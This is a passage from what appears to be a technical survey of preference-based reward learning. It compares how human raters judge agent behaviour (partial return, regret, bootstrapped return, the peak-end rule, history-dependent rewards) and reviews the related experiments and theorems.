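
In another of their examples, the plain sum strongly favours the worse driving. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts with a car about to hit the wall and shows it escaping with a scrape. Suppose a safe position is worth 0, an unavoidable crash −100 and a scrape −10. The speeding car has a partial return of 0 because nothing bad has happened yet, but the value of its position has fallen from 0 to −100, so its regret is 100. The escaping car has a partial return of −10. If a scrape was the best it could manage, its starting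 position was also worth −10, so its regret is 0. Regret therefore strongly favours the second clip.

The start value matters when clips begin in different places. Suppose one agent starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it, while another starts three steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. The second agent still ends closer to the goal. If a person adds the reward in each clip to the value of its last state, the first agent scores −10 and the second scores −7, so the second is judged better. Regret also accounts for where each agent began, so the first agent is judged better, with a regret of 0 compared with 4 for the second. Knox and colleagues thought people might well ignore the start value, and tested a model without it as an alternative to regret.

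If both segments begin in the same state, their start values cancel. If both also end in terminal states, where no more reward is available, their end values are both 0. Only the partial returns remain, so regret and the plain sum make the same predictions for such segments in a deterministic task. Most short clips stop before the task is over, so this case rarely applies to them.

Regret can include a discount as well. Each step's regret then has the weight γᵗ, the values between the first and last states still cancel, and the result is

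regret(σ) = V∗(s₀) − (Σ γᵗ rₜ + γⁿ V∗(sₙ))

The discount affects even a segment of one step, because it changes what the states before and after that step are worth.

### When chance plays a part

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula with the start and end values mixes the quality of a decision with the luck that followed. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the best action is to keep the money, and the agent's state is worth 0. A clip of someone buying a ticket has a regret of 0 − (−2) = 2 if the ticket loses and 0 − 98 = −98 if it wins. A win therefore makes a bad decision look far better than the optimal one.

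Knox and colleagues remove the luck from each step. The expected return of an action is Q∗(sₜ, aₜ), while rₜ + V∗(sₜ₊₁) is the return the agent can expect once it sees the outcome. The difference between them is the luck:

luck of step t = [rₜ + V∗(sₜ₊₁)] − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding this to the step's regret cancels the outcome and leaves V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ), which is the negated optimal advantage. The regret of a whole segment becomes

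regret(σ) = Σ [V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A∗(sₜ, aₜ)

For the winning ticket, the luck is 98 − (−1) = 99, so the regret is −98 + 99 = 1. For the losing ticket, the luck is −2 − (−1) = −1, so the regret is 2 − 1 = 1. Both clips show the same decision and now have the same score. Given the clip of the winning ticket and a clip of someone keeping the money, a person who follows the regret model picks the winning ticket only 27% of the time, while a person who adds up rewards is almost certain to pick it.

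In a deterministic task, luck is always zero, so the two formulas agree. When chance is involved, they agree only on average over the possible outcomes. In this example, the average is 1% of −98 plus 99% of 2, which is 1.

Some people may nevertheless want to judge what happened, luck included. Knox and colleagues remarked that the earlier formula would suit such people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later made it a separate model. Its score is the change in expected return:

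change in expected return = (Σ rₜ + V∗(sₙ)) − V∗(s₀)

This is the deterministic regret formula with its sign reversed, so higher is better. It measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end than at the start, whether through skill or luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a delivery game with tunnels to separate the two models. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, which is worth the risk only when the vehicle is far from its destination. Suppose a vehicle is three moves from its destination, each move gives a reward of −1, and the nearest tunnel is one move away. The tunnel is equally likely to lead to a place worth −1 or a place worth −15. Entering it has an expected return of −1 − 8 = −9, compared with −3 for driving straight to the destination.

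| What the clip shows | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move towards the destination | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel, lucky exit | −1 | 6 | +1 |
| Tunnel, unlucky exit | −1 | 6 | −13 |

The plain sum of rewards is the same for these clips. Regret measures the quality of the decision, so it ranks the sensible move above the tunnel whichever exit the tunnel leads to. A person who judges by change in expected return, which depends on the result, picks the lucky exit over the sensible move 73% of the time.

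These differences limit what we can learn from deterministic tasks. The people in the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues judged a deterministic game, so any support it gives to regret applies equally to change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, since together they contain more information than either alone. In their example, partial return shows that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

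### The cost of computing regret

The optimal state values depend on the reward function, so a program that uses regret to fit that function would in principle have to solve the whole task again after each small adjustment.

Knox and colleagues avoid this by using successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of countable features, such as coins collected or stretches of road driven. For each of a fixed set of policies, the program computes in advance how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter from every state. If a policy would cross six road squares and collect one coin, its value is −5 when the reward is −1 per road square and +1 per coin. If the coin reward changes to +3, the program can update the value to −3 without solving the task again. It approximates the optimal value by the value of the best policy in the set.

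The quality of this approximation is limited by the policies in the set. For their delivery game, Knox and colleagues generated the policies from 70 random reward functions and left out any that were optimal under the true reward, so that the set did not already contain the answer. Fitting was slower than with the plain sum, and the loss sometimes jumped after reaching a low point, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss. They consider the extra computation worthwhile if it reduces the number of human judgements needed. They also note that early research on inferring rewards from people's actions faced the same difficulty, and that the field has since made a lot of progress on it.

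### What the model assumes about people

The regret model keeps the logistic rule and its assumptions about mistakes, but also assumes that people give credit for a good decision that turns out badly. For this to hold in a game with tunnels, people would have to approve of a distant vehicle entering a tunnel even when it comes out somewhere worse. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions affects which they judge.

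The most disputed assumption is that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy argue that this is untenable in many applications, because one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well. Under the regret model, a program can recover a person's reward function only if the person is right about how the environment works and what the best policy is. If they are wrong about either, the program may take the mistake as evidence of what they want.

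The logistic rule allows for random errors but not for consistent ones. A chess novice may dislike every clip of a queen sacrifice, even when the sacrifice wins by force. More comparisons from the novice would not correct this error. A program given that the sacrifice was optimal under a reward for winning would have to infer that the novice also cares about keeping the queen.

Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption is less accurate for people with less expertise. They compare it with a common assumption in imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations and treats them as optimal apart from some noise. To test their assumption under poor conditions, they designed their delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best move was hard to work out from most squares. Regret still predicted people's choices better than the plain sum did.

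That result answers only part of the objection. The participants had already learned the game's rules and rewards, and Knox and colleagues excluded those who did poorly on a test of their understanding. The result suggests that people who know how a task works can judge decisions fairly well without calculating the best one. It provides little evidence about people who misunderstand the task, the main concern of Marklund and Van Roy.

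Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that following the regret model need not take much effort, since people in their experiments tended towards it without being told to. They distinguish these quick, intuitive judgements from deliberate calculation. On this view, regret describes the pattern in people's choices, whether or not they estimate optimal advantages while watching a clip.

The plain sum requires no assumptions about expertise, but it does require the strong assumption that people disregard where a segment starts, where it ends and how much luck it involved. In 2023, Knox and colleagues wrote that such preferences are probably rare, but acknowledged that regret does not describe everyone's preferences either.

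### Comparing with the agent's usual behaviour

Regret compares each action with the best one available. Earlier research on feedback for single actions used a different standard, the agent's current behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that a trainer's praise or criticism reflects the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π:

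A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Unlike the optimal advantage, the advantage under the agent's current policy can be positive, and it changes as the agent learns. Suppose three actions in some state lead to returns of −10, −6 and −4. For an agent that nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +4, so it deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −2, so it deserves criticism. The middle action's optimal advantage is −2 throughout.

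MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker rated the dog on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. On its first two walks, it cut through the green squares for one group of workers, took a safe detour for another, and took the best route for the rest. On the third walk, it took the safe detour for everyone, so all the workers judged the same first step.

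| First two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers whose dog had improved tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. The group that had seen the dog cross the green squares differed significantly from each of the other two groups. Those two did not differ significantly from each other. Feedback therefore depended on what the dog had done before, so a fixed comparison with the best route cannot explain it.

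The results do not fully match the advantage over current behaviour either. If a dog always took the detour, another detour was no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so the advantage was zero. Yet the workers judging this dog gave the most negative feedback on average. They may have been comparing its route with the best one. People may use both standards, praising improvement but still criticising behaviour that falls short and does not improve.

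MacGlashan and colleagues built their COACH algorithm on this idea. It uses each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and makes praised actions more likely, without first learning a reward function. They used it to train a physical robot in five behaviours. They showed that the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same condition for a variant called E-COACH, in which feedback also affects earlier decisions.

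A person who compares two clips may have no clear idea of how the agent usually behaves, especially if the clips come from different stages of training. But if they judge the clips against that usual behaviour, the regret formula for deterministic tasks is the same except that V^π replaces V∗. For two clips with the same starting state, the choice then depends on the reward in each clip and on how well the person expects this agent, with its usual mistakes, to do from the last state.

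## Judging where the behaviour leads

A person may expect a clip to lead somewhere good and be wrong. The regret model leaves no room for this mistake, because it scores each segment by the true values of its states under optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return, which adds the value that the person assigns to the last state to the reward within the segment:

bootstrapped return(σ) = Σ rₜ + V(sₙ)

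Here V(sₙ) is the reward the person expects after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues had briefly considered the same formula with optimal values. Marklund and Van Roy allow any values, including ones based on false beliefs about the environment or about how the agent will act.

### How beliefs change a choice

In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Clip A shows the robot taking one step to the left end of the grid, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure on the right. Most people would choose B, but someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose A.

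For example, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells and the robot starts in the second. Reaching the treasure in the seventh cell adds 10 to its reward, and each step subtracts 1.

| How the person judges | Clip A | Clip B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return, believes the left end is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrapped return, believes the grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.95 |

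Suppose the grid does not wrap around but the person thinks it does. A program that uses the regret model and knows the true layout can explain the preference for A only by inferring a large reward at the left end. A program that uses bootstrapped return can instead give the left end a high value without inferring a large reward there.

The program can distinguish the two explanations because a reward counts whenever the robot collects it, while a value counts only for the cell where the clip ends. Suppose one clip shows the robot stepping to the left end and back, and another shows it stepping to the right and back. Both clips end in the second cell and carry a penalty of 2, so the value the person assigns to that cell doesn't affect the comparison. A person who only expects good things to follow from the left end is therefore indifferent between the clips, but one who finds the left end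 itself rewarding prefers the first.

In the same way, the program can record the chess novice's dislike of queen sacrifices as a low value for positions without the queen. An agent that understands chess better than the novice can then still sacrifice its queen when this wins the game.

Marklund and Van Roy cite the rewards learned in the robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues as evidence that people look ahead. That evidence is weak, because those rewards were learned from a program's answers, not people's. The Enduro raters, who credited progress towards overtaking, are a better example.

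### The Alignment Theorem

People can compare clips, but an agent's designer needs to know which long-run behaviour people want. Marklund and Van Roy represent long-run behaviour as a lottery, a set of possible endless futures with a probability for each. Any policy in any environment produces such a lottery. Their Alignment Theorem, which assumes two axioms, states when preferences between clips reveal preferences between lotteries.

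The first axiom is that some reward function ranks lotteries as the person does. A lottery ranks higher if its average reward per step is higher or, when the averages are equal, if it gains more reward along the way.

The second axiom links clips to lotteries through the person's beliefs about how the agent will act and how the environment will respond. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with that clip and continues according to these beliefs. The beliefs can be false, but they must imply that the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run does not depend on where the clip ended.

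If these axioms hold, some reward function r and value function V give a bootstrapped return that reproduces all the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r also ranks every lottery as the person does, including lotteries from environments the person misunderstands.

The proof shows what the person's false beliefs affect. Suppose the person expects an average reward of r̄ per step in the long run. Subtracting r̄ from the reward of every step gives the relative reward. The expected sum of relative rewards after the clip is finite, so it can serve as V. The person's beliefs affect the relative reward only through r̄, which is the same at every step. Subtracting it therefore changes the average of every endless future by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The person's other beliefs affect only V, which the designer can discard.

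A person who judges by the plain sum gives every final state a value of zero, which can violate the second axiom. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state without reward, which the person imagines the agent entering as soon as the clip ends. The plain sum is then the special case in which the person expects nothing more to happen.

### Learning rewards and values together

For bootstrapped return, the program fits r and V to the choices in the usual way, as two separate functions. Unlike with regret, this doesn't require solving the task or knowing how the environment works. The designer then trains the agent on r alone.

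Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. Both gave that corner a reward of 1 and every other square 0. Both expected the robot to get one step closer 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it was. One knew the robot could not pass through the outer walls, while the other believed it could and would come out on the opposite side of the grid.

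This belief led them to value the bottom left corner very differently. The first person counted eight moves from there to the goal, and the second counted two. With the occasional delay, these take about 8.9 and 2.2 steps on average. Both expected the robot to earn 1 per step once it arrived, so each earlier step was a loss of 1 against the long-run average. The corner's relative value was therefore −8.9 for the first person and −2.2 for the second.

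The program was trained on comparisons of random clips of length 3. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy left out comparisons in which both clips ended in the same square. The program recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the root mean squared error down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, considering that Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for an Atari game. It took so many partly because the program learned a separate number for each square and could not generalise from one to another. Another reason is that large values make the effect of the rewards hard to detect. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 and 8, learning became much slower. Under the logistic rule, if two clips have equally good endings, an extra reward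 of 1 raises the probability of choosing a clip from 50% to 73%. If the clip is already ahead by 8 because of its ending, the same reward raises the probability from 99.97% to 99.99%, a difference that is almost impossible to detect.

Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when the end states had large values, because those values then cancelled. This suggests choosing clips that end in the same state, although they are hard to find in many tasks. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped return model exactly, so the experiment tests the learning method and not whether real people judge this way.

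### When people judge in some other way

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the person follows one model and the program assumes another. The table shows whether the program recovers a reward function that matches the person's goals, given unlimited comparisons. The results for people who judge by regret assume that the agent knows how the environment really works.

| The person judges by | Program assumes plain sum | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
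|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return succeeds in the first row because the program can set every value to zero. With regret and correct beliefs, the program can again set every value to zero and learn the advantages as if they were rewards. The advantages rank policies in the same order as the true reward does.

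Bootstrapped return also fails, however, if the person judges by regret and has false beliefs. Someone who thinks the treasure grid wraps around sees a step left from the left end as an excellent decision. The program learns a high reward for that step, and an agent trained on this reward keeps walking into the wall. Bootstrapped return therefore protects against false beliefs only if people judge by reward and expected future rather than by the quality of each decision.

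An example with two states, good and bad, shows how the regret model can fail when people judge by summed reward. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state. In the good state, staying gives a reward of −0.1 and moving gives 0. In the bad state, both actions give −1. The best policy is to stay in the good state and receive −0.1 per step. But a person who compares single steps by their reward prefers moving out of the good state to staying there, since 0 is more than −0.1. A program that treats this preference as a judgement of advantage infers that moving is the better decision. Its agent goes to the bad state, and even if it always moves straight back, its reward averages −0.5 per step.

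A program that assumes the plain sum can also make the opposite error and treat the value of an ending as reward. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. Their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person picks the first action 82% of the time. If this pair is common enough in the data, the program gives the first action the higher reward. This can happen even if the person's values are correct, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can lead to severely misaligned policies.

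### Limits of the theorem

The condition on long-run behaviour is a strong assumption, because it requires a clip's effect on the future to fade. Suppose a working robot earns a reward of 1 per step, and a clip shows it falling down the stairs and breaking permanently. The loss grows by 1 with every step the robot would otherwise have worked, so no finite value for the clip's last state can represent it. A task that ends can still meet the condition if every win, loss or crash leads to the same finished state, with no further reward.

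The theorem also assumes that the person's beliefs about the environment are fixed. A clip of a robot passing through a wall might change those beliefs, and Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling people as uncertain about the environment so that they can learn from what they see. They also assume that the reward depends on states the person can observe. If the person sees only part of what happened, the agent may learn to make the visible part look good.

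The theorem is about one person's preferences, but most datasets combine choices from many raters. If some raters think the grid wraps around and others do not, no single value function fits them all. Some of the disagreement could then end up in the learned reward. The simulation avoided this problem by fitting each person's choices separately.

### When regret and bootstrapped return agree

Despite these differences, the two models often predict the same choices. In a deterministic task, the regret of a segment is the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return, provided that V is the optimal value function V∗. For two segments that start in the same state s₀, the difference in regret is

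regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) = [V∗(s₀) − B(σ₂)] − [V∗(s₀) − B(σ₁)] = B(σ₁) − B(σ₂)

where B is the bootstrapped return. The start value cancels, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note, and the logistic rule gives the same probability under either model. In the corridor, for example, the bootstrapped returns of the two segments are −5 and −9, which differ by 4, just as the regrets do.

An experiment that uses only such pairs therefore cannot show which model people follow. The models' predictions can differ when the clips start in different states, luck affects the outcome or the person's values are wrong. Even when the models agree, a program can draw different conclusions from the choices depending on which model it assumes. Under regret, it has to derive the values from the reward and the true environment, but under bootstrapped return it can choose them freely.

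### What people think the agent can do

The value of the last state also depends on who is acting. A narrow mountain road is a worse place for a beginner than for an expert driver. In the model Assmus and colleagues use, the person estimates how well the agent in the clip will do if it continues with its current policy. This is easier than working out the best policy, because the clip shows how the agent behaves.

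Assmus and colleagues allow for errors in this estimate and show how clip length affects them. Their model discounts the estimate because it concerns what happens at the end of the clip. With γ = 0.99, 96% of the error remains in the score of a 5-step clip, but only 61% in that of a 50-step clip. However, longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, so the best length is a compromise. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the total number of steps the simulated rater could watch.

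Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask what people should believe about the agent in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their main example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if raters prefer it and training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge.

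Their model replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the person expects the trained agent to follow. If the clips start in the same state and the task is deterministic and undiscounted, this is equivalent to comparing their bootstrapped returns, using the state values the person expects for this agent.

Although the models are similar, the two papers treat beliefs differently. Marklund and Van Roy separate out the person's beliefs and let the agent plan with its own knowledge. Dandekar and colleagues consider agents that learn their actions from the preferences, so a person's mistaken belief can directly produce a bad action. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy the agent can learn from the available clips. If the agent can represent any policy and has unlimited noiseless comparisons, the ideal belief is that the agent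 will act optimally.

They also limit how much harm a mistake can do. If a person's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With an error of 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 20 in the worst case, where the agent spends all its time in the affected state. If it spends 5% of its discounted time there, the limit is 1. The proof assumes single-step clips, noiseless choices and a separate action for each state, so it does not cover neural networks that generalise between states.

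Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent that had to cross a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. It sometimes took a random action, and the simulated raters assumed either the right rate of random actions or a wrong one. These were the average returns:

| Agent's rate of random actions | Raters assume none | Raters assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
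| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was very unreliable, but raters who assumed a perfect agent got better results at a rate of 0.1. The experiment therefore supports the idea that assuming a perfect agent can do harm, but not that accurate beliefs are always best.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs about an agent affect real choices by asking 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

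After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. For each person, the analysis averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash answered more cautiously is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

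This is good evidence that a single video can change preferences, but weaker evidence of why. A crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they expect from this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed, and had GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash, which supports their explanation. The attention checks excluded over 40% of the participants, which is a further reason for caution. The study did not train a car on the answers, so it does not show that better-informed raters would produce a better driver.

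Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and showing them examples of its current behaviour as training proceeds. They stress that the examples should be representative, because a selection that hides the agent's failures would manipulate the raters' choices.

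## Judging the segment as a whole

Most of the scores described so far are sums of one number per step. Someone watching a clip may instead form one overall impression of it, in which a single moment outweighs the rest or an early event changes the meaning of a later one. Much of the evidence for this comes from psychologists who asked people to look back on painful and pleasant experiences.

### The peak and the end

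According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by roughly the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. This implies duration neglect, meaning that the length of the experience has little or no effect of its own.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students each did two trials with a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial, done with the other hand, also began with 60 seconds at 14 °C, but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although anyone adding up the discomfort would have chosen the short one, since the long trial contained all of its pain and more.

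The students also reported their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points during the extra half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 5 did. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because the two trials had equally bad peaks and the long one ended better only for the first group. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgements correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16).

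An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman is closer to reward learning, where raters judge someone else's behaviour. People read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. Across all the series, the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and duration for only another 3%.

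Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compare two ways memory might work. If people replayed an experience like a film, they could add up its moments, but if they kept only a few snapshots, they would be more likely to average them, since snapshots don't record how long anything lasted. In one experiment, 32 students watched plotless film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier. Their mean ratings of overall pleasure were 53 out of 100 for the long versions of the pleasant clips (about 110 seconds) and 50 for the short versions (about 37 seconds), which was not a significant difference.

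Duration neglect by itself hardly matters when people compare clips of equal length. The average reward over 25 steps is the sum divided by 25, so both rank the clips in the same order. The extra weight on the peak and the end can change the order. Suppose one clip has the rewards (0, −8, 0, 0) and another has (−3, −3, −3, −3). Their sums are −8 and −12, so under the logistic rule a person who adds up rewards picks the first clip 98% of the time. Their peak-end averages are −4 and −3, so a person who follows the peak-end rule picks it only 27% of the time. Recency weighting would not reverse the order here, because it gives the single bad moment less weight.

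*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes evidence that the rule weakens some weeks after an experience and works less well for mild experiences. The delay hardly affects raters, who answer within seconds. When people evaluated an ordinary day, the duration-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their evaluations, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Watching a simulated robot is probably more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water.

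How a program presents the clips may matter too. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) showed the two clips side by side in an endless loop with no time limit, so people could watch every part many times. They hoped this would partly reduce the peak-end effect. They still used the plain sum, but acknowledged that its advantage is simplicity and mathematical convenience, not good psychological evidence.

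### What a sum of Markovian rewards cannot express

Even a rater with a perfect memory can have preferences that no sum of Markovian rewards would reproduce. Suppose a robot walks through two corridors and keeps to the left or the right in each. The person doesn't mind which side it uses, provided it uses the same side in both. If the state records only where the robot is now, each side of each corridor has a fixed reward:

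same side: L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂

different sides: L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂

The two scores in each row add up to the same total, L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so the acceptable walks cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. Multiplying the rewards by a fixed weight for each corridor doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the weighted rewards.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a similar result for policies. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. A policy that takes the same action in both states must then be optimal too, so no Markovian reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal.

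As with the robot that should wash a cup, the reward becomes Markovian again if the state also includes which side the robot used in the first corridor. This works only if the designer knows in advance which facts about the past matter to the person.

### A rater with a hidden state

A program can also try to learn what the rater keeps track of. In the model that Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) propose in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, the rater has a hidden state h that accumulates information during the clip:

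score(σ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

At each step, the function δ updates the hidden state, and the reward then depends on the updated hidden state, the current state and the action. The mathematics is the same whether the hidden state stands for a fact about the environment that the rater notices but that is missing from the recorded state, or for something about the rater, such as a changing mood or a memory of the worst moment so far.

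One of their test tasks takes place in a square room with a key zone and a treasure zone. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the treasure zone after visiting the key zone. The hidden state is 0 until the agent collects the key and 1 afterwards, but the recorded state is only the agent's position. A Markovian reward based on the recorded state therefore has to be the same in the treasure zone with and without the key.

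Early and colleagues trained several models on the total reward of each trajectory and then checked the models' predictions, both for the totals and for the individual steps. The hidden-state models used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. These were the mean squared errors on the key task:

| Model | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
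| Markovian | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Hidden state, predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Hidden state, predicts each step's reward | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The memory clearly helped. The model in the middle row predicted the totals best, but its rewards for individual steps were nearly as inaccurate as those of the Markovian model. A model that fits judgements of whole trajectories well may therefore still fail to recover the rewards behind them.

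An agent also needs the hidden state to act well, because it can't work out from its position alone whether to fetch the key or go straight to the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore gave their agents the learned hidden state along with the learned reward. Agents that received the true reward without any hidden state did poorly.

A program generated all the labels by computing the exact total for each trajectory, which is far more informative than a choice between two clips. The method tolerated a good deal of noise. Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the key task's labels before the method's best model did as badly as the Markovian model did with correct labels. The experiments show that a program can recover such a memory if the rater has one, but they are not evidence that people judge this way.

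### Giving some moments more weight

The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues combines history with unequal weights:

score(σ) = Σ wₜ(σ) · r(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, computes both the history-dependent rewards r and the weights wₜ. The weights add to 1, so the score is a weighted average, much like the average of snapshots that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe. The peak-end rule is close to a special case in which the peak and the end each have weight one half.

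Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons for each task. They then trained agents from fixed datasets of earlier behaviour, using rewards learned in three ways. One was a Markovian reward with equal weights, and another was a history-dependent reward with equal weights, based on the LSTM design of Early and colleagues. These are the average results, with the benchmark's own reward for comparison:

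| Tasks | Markovian, equal weights | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The robot arm numbers are success rates in per cent, and the others are scores relative to an expert's. Preference Transformer did best of the three, by a wide margin in the mazes. Adding history without unequal weights made little difference in the mazes and lowered the robot arm's success rate, so history alone doesn't explain the improvement. The unequal weights may explain it, but Preference Transformer also replaced the LSTM with a different network, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

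Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a program that adds up the benchmark's own reward. The plain sum models this program exactly, yet Preference Transformer still performed strongly. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history produces a reward that agents learn from more easily. This could also explain some of its success with human labels, so a better agent is only weak evidence that the raters used history or unequal weights.

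The human labels disagreed with the program's at a high rate across the tasks, and the two rival methods often did much worse with human labels. In one pair of maze clips, the human rater considered which way the simulated ant was heading, while the program did not. But a Markovian model can also explain this if the rater judges where the behaviour is leading, which regret and bootstrapped return both allow for.

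An experiment by Kim and colleagues makes a stronger case for letting the reward depend on history. Using 300 comparisons, they taught the simulated robot Hopper to do two backflips in a single jump, which an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn. Hopper's body is in much the same position after one rotation as after two, so the reward has to depend on how many rotations Hopper has completed.

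When Kim and colleagues train an agent, they give it only the learned rewards and discard the weights. This makes sense if the weights describe what catches the rater's attention, since a moment is not more valuable just because it is easy to notice. If the weights describe how much each moment matters, discarding them loses part of the person's goal. It is hard to tell from people's choices which of these the weights describe, because a weight of 0.5 on a reward of 4 adds as much to the score as a weight of 0.25 on a reward of 8.

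### Choosing the weights in advance

Other methods get the weights from outside the comparisons. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) train a transformer to predict what will happen next in the environment. They treat a step as important if the transformer weights it heavily in its prediction. They then fit the reward function to the comparisons while encouraging it to divide each clip's total reward in proportion to importance. If the current fit gives a clip a total of 10 and one step has 30% of the importance, the fitting procedure pulls that step's reward towards 3.

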